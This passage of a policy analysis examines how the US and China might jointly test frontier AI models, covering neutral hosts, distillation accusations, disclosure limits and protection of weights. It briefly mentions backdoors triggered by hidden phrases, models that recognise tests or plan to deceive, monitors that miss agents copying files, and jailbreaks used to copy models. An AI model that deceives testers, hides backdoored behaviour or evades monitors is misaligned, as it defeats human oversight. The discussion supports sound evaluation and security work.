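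Access is a more immediate problem. Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy told reporters in October that Singapore gets no priority access to the company's unreleased models, Koh writes. CAISI does get such access. For now, Singapore would usually test American models after their public release.

Singapore's testers also have little money compared with the companies they would examine. The Digital Trust Centre has a grant of S$50 million, which started in October 2022 and also pays for research on other kinds of digital trust. In May 2026, OpenAI committed S$300 million, six times as much, to Singapore's AI industry.

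Computing power is probably less of a constraint than expertise. At one byte each, Kimi K3.1 Pro's roughly 3 trillion weights would take up about 3,000 gigabytes of memory. One running copy would therefore need at least 22 high-end AI chips with 141 gigabytes each, or three typical servers. A national institute can afford this. Running hundreds of long hacking attempts at once would take many more chips, but the two sides could pay for them. Hiring people good enough at elicitation to match CAISI would be harder, particularly with the same companies offering them jobs.

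The chips also raise a political difficulty, because the best ones are American designs and Washington controls their export. A closed American model would most likely run on American cloud servers too, so the United States could stop a test in Singapore without Singapore's cooperation. It did something similar in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos model. The ban would have forced a Singaporean team to stop partway through testing Mythos.

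Beijing has shown that it can exert control over companies in Singapore too. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to Meta that December for $2 billion. China blocked the sale and ordered the companies to undo it, on the grounds that Manus still had operations in China. Ang reports that Manus's legal status as a Singaporean company made no difference. Beijing could exert the same control over a Chinese model on a Singaporean server, at least while the developer's staff and offices are in China.

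Singapore also has a financial interest in one of the companies it might test. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February, and more than 1,500 of the Singapore government's technology staff use Anthropic's coding tool. These ties would hardly matter if Singapore only provided the venue, but if it certified models, a Chinese developer whose model failed while Anthropic's Claude passed would certainly raise them.

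### Other possible hosts

Switzerland has the longest record of hosting American and Chinese diplomacy on AI. Officials from the two countries held their first talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance there in the summer of 2026. These events are evidence that Switzerland can host meetings, but not much evidence that it could run tests, because neither needed a laboratory.

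A UN body would have a broader claim to neutrality. All 193 member states were invited to the Geneva dialogue, which could draw on an independent scientific panel's first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN in September that the world might need an institution to set common technical standards for AI, and named the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models.

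A body like the International Telecommunication Union could write a shared testing standard and leave others to apply it, which would expose no one's secrets. The IAEA also sends inspectors into countries, and a similar body for AI would need access that OpenAI and Alibaba are reluctant to give anyone. Balakrishnan wants every country to have a stake in whatever arrangement emerges. This would make the results more widely accepted, but it would also give many more governments a say in who tests the models and who reads the findings. The Trump administration is unlikely to agree to either kind of body soon.

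China has helped to create an organisation of its own. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include "beneficial, safe and fair AI development", according to the World Internet Conference report. It could be a good place for its members to learn how to test models, but it could hardly be a neutral host for tests of American and Chinese models, because China would control the site. No American developer would want to send an unreleased model to Shanghai, just as Moonshot would not want to send one to CAISI's offices.

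The British AI Security Institute is probably the most skilled candidate outside the two countries, and it has tested leading models from both. But it tested OpenAI's o1 and Kimi K3 together with the American government, so China would see it as being on the American side. The countries with the most experience of testing dangerous capabilities tend to be close to the United States, since that is how they got access to the models. Singapore is a compromise, because it has less expertise than Britain but is more likely to be acceptable to China.

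### A standards body with authorised auditors

MacCarthy proposes a neutral standards body and authorised auditors, so no single country would have to do all the certification. His argument is largely commercial. Washington and Beijing are each moving towards banning the other country's models, and he thinks bans would be expensive. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash use Chinese models, and by one analyst's count they account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. A certificate would let American companies keep using Chinese models and give Chinese developers a reason to submit to testing.

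American developers would have less reason to take part, because they have no official sales in China to protect. It is also unclear how neutral the system would be. MacCarthy writes that foreign open models would need to pass "specific US safety certifications", and that China might set up a similar system or rely on the American one. Cai has said that China will not join a framework that the United States defines. The proposal would need Chinese experts to help write the standards from the start.

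Singapore has begun to authorise auditors on a small scale. In October 2026 the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up to promote AI testing, named the first five companies in an accreditation scheme, including PwC Singapore and the testing firm Resaro. The foundation checks each company's technical skill, operations and finances. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The scheme is meant to help businesses find testers for the AI applications they use, which is a very different task from judging whether a frontier model could help to cause an epidemic. Still, a neutral body could also approve testers for one subject at a time, starting with the least sensitive.

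Auditors would also need a special rule for open-weight models. A certificate based only on the version the developer released would be little guide to what the model can do after a criminal retrains it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends testing for this before release by deliberately retraining the model for harm. An auditor who did that would create a dangerous model and have to destroy it afterwards.

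### Can a neutral host keep a secret?

The obvious objection is that a neutral host may not be secure. It could leak secrets by accident, an employee could sell them, or a foreign intelligence service could break in. A laboratory holding unreleased models from both countries would attract capable spy agencies around the world, including American and Chinese ones. Adding a third party therefore creates another place where secrets could leak and where someone could plant the kind of backdoor that worries Bucknall and colleagues.

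Supporters can reply that testing in a neutral country should be compared with letting the rival test the model directly. A Chinese team testing an American model would see its answers, while a neutral host would pass on only what both sides had agreed to share, and China would have to steal the rest. Singapore would also have a great deal to lose from a leak, since much of its appeal to foreign companies rests on being, as Wong puts it, reliable and trusted. This is a good reason to expect the host to be honest, but it does not protect against theft.

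The two sides could also check the host's arrangements. Under the Open Skies Treaty, a country about to be photographed could inspect the foreign aircraft before it took off, or provide its own aircraft instead. Similarly, each developer could inspect the testing room beforehand or supply the machines that its model ran on. Secure rooms and hardware would further reduce the danger but not remove it.

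The harm from a leak depends on what the host holds. If its secret questions leak, the two countries have to write new ones, which is expensive and embarrassing, and the leak is more serious if the questions contain knowledge about weapons. If the weights of a closed American model leak, the developer can never get them back. It would therefore make sense for a first host to hold only questions on less sensitive subjects and to leave closed models on their developers' servers, though it would then have to trust the developers not to keep the questions.

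## The case against opening models to the rival country

Even a trustworthy host would not satisfy every critic. Some American experts would keep Chinese testers away from American models in any country, and some Chinese experts expect the US government to use test results against Chinese companies. Other critics accept some contact but object to particular terms, which negotiators can change.

### American objections to any access

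The fullest American case is *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Remler calls China's advanced AI a "serious and growing threat", mainly because he thinks the Chinese state can use any Chinese company as an instrument, since a 2017 law requires every Chinese organisation and citizen to assist the country's intelligence work. The same would apply to any Chinese tester, including a university researcher with no wish to spy.

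Remler wants the United States to test Chinese models much more, but without China's involvement. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and Congress would provide $10–20 million a year for the work. The national laboratories would run classified tests of the models' abilities in military planning, hacking and biological weapons design. American diplomats would meet monthly with nine partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and agree on a common way to evaluate Chinese AI.

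Open weights make much of this testing possible without China's consent. But 72 hours after an open-weight release, it is too late to fix the copies people already have, and the early results on Kimi K3 were possible only because Moonshot launched the model before publishing its weights. Chinese companies may also publish less if Beijing applies its national security laws to advanced AI, which officials were considering in July, according to *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026).

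Remler also argues that Washington should worry less about how far Chinese models trail American ones and more about what the Chinese models can do. He warned that a system too weak to hack autonomously in early 2026 might be able to by the end of the year. In July, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network. These growing capabilities are a good reason for the United States to want access to Chinese models before their release, and it can get that access only through cooperation or espionage.

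In November the chairmen behind the House Homeland Security Committee report compared Chinese AI with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small rural carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it cost taxpayers billions. The comparison supports testing Chinese models before American companies come to depend on them, but it has little bearing on whether Chinese experts should take part.

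Some recent evidence supports the fear that Chinese testers would gather intelligence. At a closed meeting in Singapore in April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model* reports that American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) gives an older example, a 2006 technology agreement with China built around the American Westinghouse AP1000 nuclear reactor.

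A test can reveal much less than a reactor deal. If Chinese testers sent ordinary queries to a model already on sale, they would learn little that Chinese users can't find out through a proxy. The developer would see their queries and learn what Chinese experts look for, so both sides would gain intelligence, though perhaps not equally. Remler recognises that American testers' queries could also be exposed, and he prefers the national laboratories partly because commercial cloud companies could log sensitive queries.

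Limiting testing to released models is less reassuring if the testers get a version without safeguards. Washington could control that access through export licences. The June order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most powerful models by requiring a licence to export or transfer them, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. A licence could also let a few named testers use one version of a model for a week under supervision.

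In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire objects mainly to the timing. He accepts that both countries want to stop terrorists from using AI to build a biological weapon, and he would allow talks limited to safety. But he doubts that Beijing will accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. He would first tighten export controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24 months, and would give China no help with advanced AI in the meantime.

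Washington was not following that strategy in May. It had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), though Nvidia had not delivered any by then. If AI is like nuclear security, waiting for the right moment may also leave the two countries with no experts who know how to work together when it comes. RAND found that earlier dealings between the United States and the Soviet Union helped them share nuclear locks, while a lack of such dealings hindered sharing with China and Pakistan.

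None of this will persuade someone who believes that the Chinese state will exploit any contact. For everyone else, an arrangement need not depend on trust. A September column in Jewish World Review argues that each side needs to know only enough about what the other fears, and how it is responding, to keep suspicion under control.

### American objections to particular terms

American officials may worry that China will demand something in return for taking part. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Beijing has done this with earlier arrangements between the two countries. McGuire similarly writes that the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva to explain the shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The Fudan researchers still consider chips the "most practically consequential and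 readily verifiable test" of sincerity in talks on AI.

The September talks are mildly reassuring on this point. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed a system for reporting AI incidents and that negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion. Within days, China agreed to an incident channel. But such a channel requires very little of Beijing, which could demand much larger concessions in return for access to an unreleased model.

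Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to want the arrangement about equally. They see some sign of this in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Swapping access to one model for access to another would also help, since the exchange itself would give each side something in return.

China might also suspend testing during an unrelated dispute. Chinese officials did not answer hotline calls after the bombing of their embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an air collision near Hainan in 2001. Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Karson and Koh would therefore put civilian agencies in charge of an incident channel. American politics can also interrupt contact, as it did after the Geneva talks.

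A suspended test does less harm than an unanswered hotline, because both teams keep the results they already have. The greater danger is to a company that has promised not to launch its model until the test is over. The terms could let the company launch after a set date, even if the foreign team has not finished.

President Trump objects to rules that could slow American companies down. He has said that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States in AI, and that the country that leads "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). An agreement that let Chinese testers delay an American launch would conflict with this view, but an exchange of test results would not.

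R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues against binding limits by citing two earlier arms agreements. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their fleets around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest bioweapons programmes in history. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be even easier to break unnoticed, because nothing in AI can be counted like the tonnage of a battleship. It still supports regular talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms.

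R Street would presumably accept a joint test but reject a clause requiring developers to retrain any model that scored too high. Negotiators could drop that clause and let each developer decide what to do about a bad result. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but both governments might then learn that a model was dangerous when neither had promised to act.

### Chinese fears of a pretext for bans

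Chinese critics worry that the United States will use its evaluations as an excuse to shut out Chinese companies. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies amid accusations that they had copied American models through distillation. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", Xiao writes. She adds that American officials were considering security reviews of Chinese models, and had restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds.

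Remler's proposals would not calm these fears. He wants the Commerce Department to report twice a year on China's AI industry to inform "export controls, investment screening, and other restrictions". His group of American partners would have a standing process for joint action against Chinese developers. He also faults Washington for taking no "policy action" after publishing its earlier evaluations. A Chinese company that read this could reasonably question whether to help CAISI test its next model.

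Refusing to take part would not protect a company that publishes its model weights, because CAISI can test them anyway. By taking part, the company could challenge mistakes before the results are published and see American models go through the same tests. CAISI's findings have not all been unfavorable. For example, none of its known hijacking attacks worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The two governments could also promise not to use joint results to justify trade restrictions, but that promise would be hard to keep. It would not bind Congress, and officials who had learned that a Chinese model was dangerous could not forget that when they next discussed a ban. Better terms can therefore reduce this fear but not remove it.

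Americans who call for cooperation with China on AI often also call for containing it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay for slowing AI development for safety reasons. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, and that the United States should keep its chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reported. Yet the following day Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI.

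### The hidden code in Claude Code

China's complaint about double standards became more persuasive in the summer, when Anthropic confirmed that it had hidden code in its programming tool, Claude Code, to track users' locations. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, called the tracking an experiment that began in March. It was meant to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, and Anthropic was removing the code, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*.

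*Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) reported on 3 July that Alibaba had listed Claude Code as "high-risk" software and would ban its staff from using it from 10 July. On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry manages, warned of a "security backdoor" and said the tool could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Xiao writes that the official finding prompted Alibaba's ban, but Alibaba had told its employees about the ban the week before the warning.

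The warning covered only versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of the tool, from April to late June, and advised people to uninstall them or upgrade to a version without the code. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that users in China were never supposed to have the product. The two sides therefore agree that the code existed and tracked locations. They disagree about whether Anthropic was entitled to hide it and whether "backdoor" is a fair word for it. The word often means a hidden way into a system, but the complaint was about information going out.

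A test of Claude's hacking or biology skills would not have found this code, because it was in the software around the model. The code suggests that any exchange should require each developer to list the data its software sends back during a test. Otherwise, Chinese testers using an American tool would have good reason to suspect that it was also monitoring them, as would Americans using a Chinese company's service.

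### Who writes the tests, and where

Chinese experts also object to Washington setting the rules alone. American regulations issued in January 2026 require H200 chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University researchers write that this testing raises fears of tampering and backdoors, and that accepting it could mean recognising American authority over the supply chain. They also noted Bessent's promise in May to put "U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world".

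Tampering is less of a worry with a model than with a chip, because a developer that lends out a copy keeps the original. Who has authority over the tests is harder to settle, but it would help if each country wrote half of the tasks.

Remler fears the opposite, that China would bring its politics into the tests. He points out that China's 2025 safety framework counts "challenges to existing social order" as a risk. Both sides could avoid this by testing only for dangers they describe in similar ways, such as help with biological weapons. That would require CAISI to drop its questions about Communist Party narratives and the Chinese testers to drop their political content checks.

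China would prefer to settle global rules at the United Nations or in organisations it has helped create, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Remler thinks Beijing likes the UN because it can build coalitions of developing countries there and exclude non-governmental organisations. Chinese officials can fairly answer that two countries should not write the rules for everyone else.

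But that argument is about global rules, which a test of two models does not have to produce. China's foreign ministry said in May that the two countries, as major AI powers, should work together on AI's development and governance. They could first test one model from each side, then offer the methods to the UN without the most sensitive questions.

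## Would shared test results spread dangerous or valuable knowledge?

A rival would learn little of use from shared scores. The material behind the scores is riskier to share, since a model's full answers, the methods that brought out its best performance and the answer keys to questions about weapons could all help whoever obtained them. American officials worry most about the model's answers, because they believe Chinese laboratories already use such answers to copy American models.

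### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities. A laboratory sends the stronger model many tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. The most valuable answers set out the reasoning step by step, because the weaker model can then learn the method as well as the result. Distillation is disputed when it copies a competitor's model without permission, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the technique itself as widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading laboratories distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

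On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a House committee on China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. On 23 February, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer.

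The White House science office made the accusation official on 23 April, in memorandum NSTM-4. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks to copy the abilities of American models, according to Asia Times. He accepted that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, but warned that whoever makes them can strip out the safeguards, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports. On 22 April, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* covers both the memorandum and the bill).

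In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of taking "billions of tokens" (words or parts of words) from American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleges that the Chinese government probably knew. The same month, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) accused Alibaba alone of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently passed some customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers. If so, someone testing a Chinese model through its paid service may sometimes be testing an American one.

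The Chinese government has replied in general terms. In its first answer, about Kimi K3, the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. In September the ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique. It said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. It did not address any of the allegations about individual companies, as Stan notes in *China rejects the US distillation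 advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

The American evidence has weaknesses too. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic uses the accusations to argue for chip controls it already supported. Its counts have also changed a lot. In an earlier letter to two senators, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges from April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. The periods for the two counts overlap, so either the traffic surged in July or Anthropic missed most of it at first.

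The agencies' advisory appears to contain a mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September.

Even so, the basic accusation is hard to dismiss. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the launch. A company using Claude only for office work would have had little reason to do that.

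### How a test compares with a copying campaign

In the invented exercise described earlier, a Chinese team runs 40 hacking tasks on an American model, ten times each without safeguards and then ten times each with them, for a total of 800 attempts. Each attempt involves many exchanges, because the model tries a command, reads the result and tries another. Assuming 100 exchanges per attempt, the team would collect 80,000 exchanges. A test of 500 written questions, each asked ten times, would produce only 5,000.

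| Campaign alleged by Anthropic | Exchanges | Multiple of an 80,000-exchange test |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 150,000 | 2 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 5 |
| Moonshot, reported in February | 3.4 million | 43 |
| Z.ai, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 43 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 151 |
| MiniMax, reported in February | 13 million | 163 |
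| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 288 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1,888 |

Alibaba's alleged traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, it would have collected as many exchanges as the whole test in about 40 minutes, so a company willing to use fake accounts on this scale would gain very little from abusing an official test. But DeepSeek's first campaign was only about twice the size of the test, and Anthropic still considered it worth reporting.

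A small number of good examples can also improve a model substantially. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained one of Alibaba's open models on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%. A DeepSeek model of the same size and family scored 73% after training on 800,000 examples, so 1,000 examples produced roughly half the improvement that 800,000 did.

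That result probably overstates the danger from a hacking test. Alibaba's model had most likely been trained on plenty of mathematics already and mainly needed to learn to reason at length. A skill that a model lacks altogether should take many more examples. The thousand questions were also varied, whereas the invented exercise has only 40 tasks, and ten attempts at one task teach a model less than one attempt at each of ten tasks. A broad test with several thousand different questions would be much better training material, even if it involved fewer exchanges.

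What the testers keep therefore matters more than how many queries they send. Anthropic alleges that before the release of GLM-5.3, researchers at Z.ai turned public records of software flaws into hacking challenges, had a leading American model solve them and used Claude to grade the solutions. Until Z.ai trained on those solutions, this was more or less how an honest laboratory would test a model's hacking ability. Z.ai had first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. A joint test would require the developer to turn such safeguards off, which would give a distiller the answers it wanted.

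The simplest protection is to keep the transcripts on the developer's machines, where testers can read them but not copy them, though this slows testers down when they try to work out why a task failed. A developer can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, as Anthropic now does by having Claude summarise it. Testers lose more this way, because the full reasoning may contain the only evidence that a model suspects it is being tested or plans to deceive someone.

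Some defences against distillation could ruin a test. The three agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect copying. If a Chinese laboratory asked Claude thousands of similar questions about one subject, an automatic detector may wrongly flag this as distillation. The laboratory would not know that altered answers had made its results wrong. The developer would have to exempt the testers' accounts and promise them unaltered answers.

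### Elicitation methods

Limits on queries and transcripts don't stop an elicitation method from leaking, because a tester can often describe one in a sentence. *s1* reports that making a trained model continue whenever it tried to stop reasoning raised its score in the mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems out of 30 to 17, without any more training. Anyone who hears of this method can try it on another model within hours.

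Settings alone may explain bigger differences, such as the 12-point gap between the American and Chinese scores for DeepSeek's R1-0528. "Think step by step" began as an instruction that users typed, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now have it built into their standing instructions. So a method that an evaluator developed to measure a model can become part of the product.

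Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals can avoid this danger by improving tests of less sensitive abilities. This seems right for a method that works on only one subject, such as a better way of testing translation from Cantonese, but it is less convincing for general methods. For example, making a model reason for longer helps with mathematics and might well help with hacking too.

In the invented exercise, the two teams had to show each other their prompts and tools to settle 14 disputed tasks. A referee could instead rerun those tasks with each team's material and report only whether the model succeeded again. Both teams would then know whether the result was real without learning how the other team got it. But the losing team would be no better at testing next time, which defeats one purpose of testing together.

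### Questions and answer keys

A test question can contain dangerous knowledge. If a biology question asks why an experiment would fail, a reader can learn from the question which experiment worries experts, and from the marking guide how to fix it. Sheehan warns of a "fine line" in some areas between working out how to test for an ability and working out how to build it.

The danger of sharing test results depends on the subject. The American and Chinese governments both employ weapons scientists, who would probably learn little from a biology test. The greater risk is that the answers would spread to groups that have no such scientists. In hacking tests, the main risk is what the rival government would learn. If a test relies on a software flaw that only the NSA knows about, a Chinese tester who sees the model exploit it can report the flaw to Chinese intelligence.

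Testers can use flaws that software makers have already fixed, or harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, as Knight and Singer propose. Both give less direct results. A model that is good at helping someone grow a harmless bacterium may still be bad at helping with a dangerous one. The testers would have to estimate how closely the two abilities are related, and that estimate may itself be secret.

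Bucknall and colleagues think that tests of the systems that monitor and restrain a model carry less of this risk than tests of the model itself. Answering a question such as "does the monitor notice when an agent copies files it shouldn't?" requires no knowledge of viruses or secret flaws. But a thorough answer would include the cases that the monitor missed, which would help anyone trying to get past it.

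### Reports of weaknesses

A red-team report with enough detail for the developer to fix a jailbreak also lets other readers use it. The danger lasts until the fix reaches users. OpenAI can fix a closed model for everyone at once, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep the weakness for as long as anyone runs them.

A Chinese report on a closed American model becomes fairly harmless after a few weeks, once the developer has fixed the problem, but an American report on an open-weight Chinese model may never become harmless. The obvious answer is to test open-weight models before release. After release, a detailed report mainly helps attackers, though businesses that use the model still need a general warning.

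Each government would have reason to distrust what the other did with an unfixed weakness, given the NSA's hacking work and China's intelligence law. A tester should therefore tell the developer first and its own government later, but neither government would easily accept being told second.

The dispute over Claude Code shows that a public warning can worsen relations even after the problem has been fixed. When China's vulnerability database warned of a backdoor in July, users could already upgrade to a version without the code, so the warning gave attackers little help. Xiao says the two governments should build ways to communicate about subjects including "AI vulnerability notification". A private notice would not have settled whether Anthropic was entitled to track users, but it would have let each side explain its position before the public argument began.

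### How far ahead a rival is

Each country could also use the other's scores to judge how far ahead or behind it is. A country that learns it is behind may speed up and cut its own safety work to do so. It also learns that the ability it lacks is achievable, which makes spending money on it easier to justify. The leading country may tighten export controls if it learns that its lead is small. McGuire's plan to delay cooperation until the American lead reaches 18 to 24 months depends on someone measuring that lead.

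For models already on sale, little of this is secret. Fudan University cites a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a public ranking, in March 2026. CAISI publishes its own estimates of the gap, measured in months. Even unreleased models are not always secret. In May, Bessent said on CNBC to expect a "step-function jump" from the next Google and OpenAI models.

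The June executive order allows 30 days of access before a launch. If Chinese officials saw a model's score at the start of that period, they would learn about a month early what everyone would soon find out anyway. But the score of a model that a company uses only internally might reveal an advance that the company meant to keep quiet for a year. A rival government is also most likely to imagine the worst about these internal models. A score would calm some of those fears and confirm others, and nobody can know which before running the test.

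### What limits on disclosure would cost

The strictest rule is to report only whether the model reached a danger threshold. This hides the size of a lead and gives a developer little to train against, but the parties have to fix the threshold in advance. Otherwise, someone who could choose a new threshold each time would need at most six answers to find the exact score on a scale from 0 to 40, because each answer roughly halves the remaining range.

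A pass-or-fail report also loses the benefit of having a second team. In the invented exercise, model B reached the threshold only when the two teams combined their results. If each team had reported only "below the threshold", both governments would have concluded that model B was safe enough.

Under tiered disclosure, which the invented exercise used, only the developer gets the full record, and everyone else sees what they need. This keeps more useful detail than a pass-or-fail report, but people in the lower tiers have to trust those above them. It can also leave other companies exposed, because a jailbreak that works on Claude may also work on Gemini. Google would then need to hear about it even though it had no part in the test.

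Delay works best for elicitation methods, which lose their value as other researchers discover and publish them, but it works badly for warnings. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and its successor three months later. With a three-month delay, the British and American results would have come out just as users were moving to the successor, and K3's weights would have been public for most of those three months.

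Fixing a flaw before sharing it has the fewest drawbacks, provided that there is a deadline. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Without a deadline, a developer could keep a bad result private forever by saying that it was still working on the problem. A deadline is harder to apply to AI models, because developers cannot fully prevent jailbreaks, and testers may find a variant the day after one is blocked. For an open-weight model, the deadline has to be the release date.

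### Which findings are safe to share

Scores for models already on sale, and ordinary test settings such as time limits and the number of attempts, are the safest information to exchange. They reveal little that the other side cannot already estimate, and they would help explain disagreements like the one over R1-0528. Weaknesses that a developer has fixed in a closed model are nearly as safe to share. General findings about a kind of failure, such as that a monitor tends to lose track of an agent during long tasks, are also nearly as safe, as long as the report leaves out how to cause the failure.

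Scores for unreleased models are worth sharing with a few named officials shortly before launch. They reveal something about the rival's lead, but they are the only findings on this list that could give a government time to prepare, and the score alone is enough for that.

The two sides should not exchange full transcripts from a model with its safeguards off, unpublished general elicitation methods, answer keys to weapons questions, or details of software flaws that the maker has not fixed. Testers who find a jailbreak for an open-weight model should share it with the developer before the model is released and with almost nobody afterwards. These exclusions make a low score harder to trust, because transcripts and elicitation methods are what an expert would most want to see before believing it.

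## Can weights and trade secrets be protected during a foreign test?

Limiting what a report contains does not protect the model while foreign testers are using it. If the testers only send queries, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers. Protecting the model is harder when testers need to look inside it. Secure enclaves are the most promising tool for this, but the first closed model that outsiders tested in one was far smaller than the leading models. American or Chinese law may also forbid a test, even if engineers could run it safely.

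### Remote queries

Apart from the danger of distillation, ordinary queries pose little risk to a developer. It can give each foreign tester a named account, cap the number of requests and log everything they send. Some services also return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. These make a test more precise, because testers can read the odds of an answer directly instead of asking the same question many times. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an expert can also use them to work out the model's size and some of its internal dimensions. A cautious developer can turn them off.

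Charnock and colleagues also review research on what testers miss when they can only query a model. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and querying has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. For example, someone could train a model to write sabotaged code whenever a prompt contains a certain five-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ such phrases, so testers would almost certainly never guess the right one. They have a better chance of finding hidden behavior if they can retrain the model or examine its internal calculations.

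Outside testers' access has improved since the early criticisms of query-only testing in 2024. Some companies now let them read a model's step-by-step reasoning, which helps them tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Time is still short. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Models' ability to recognize when they are being tested has also made queries less informative.

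Removing the safeguards doesn't expose the weights any further, but a dishonest tester could use the unguarded model to help with a real cyberattack. The developer can reduce this risk by connecting the model only to a practice network, having its staff watch the sessions and closing the accounts automatically when the test ends. The developer would probably still want to know the testers well. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, when Anthropic considered Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the British AI Security Institute was the only non-American body that got access to judge its safety.

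### Supervised work and sealed rooms

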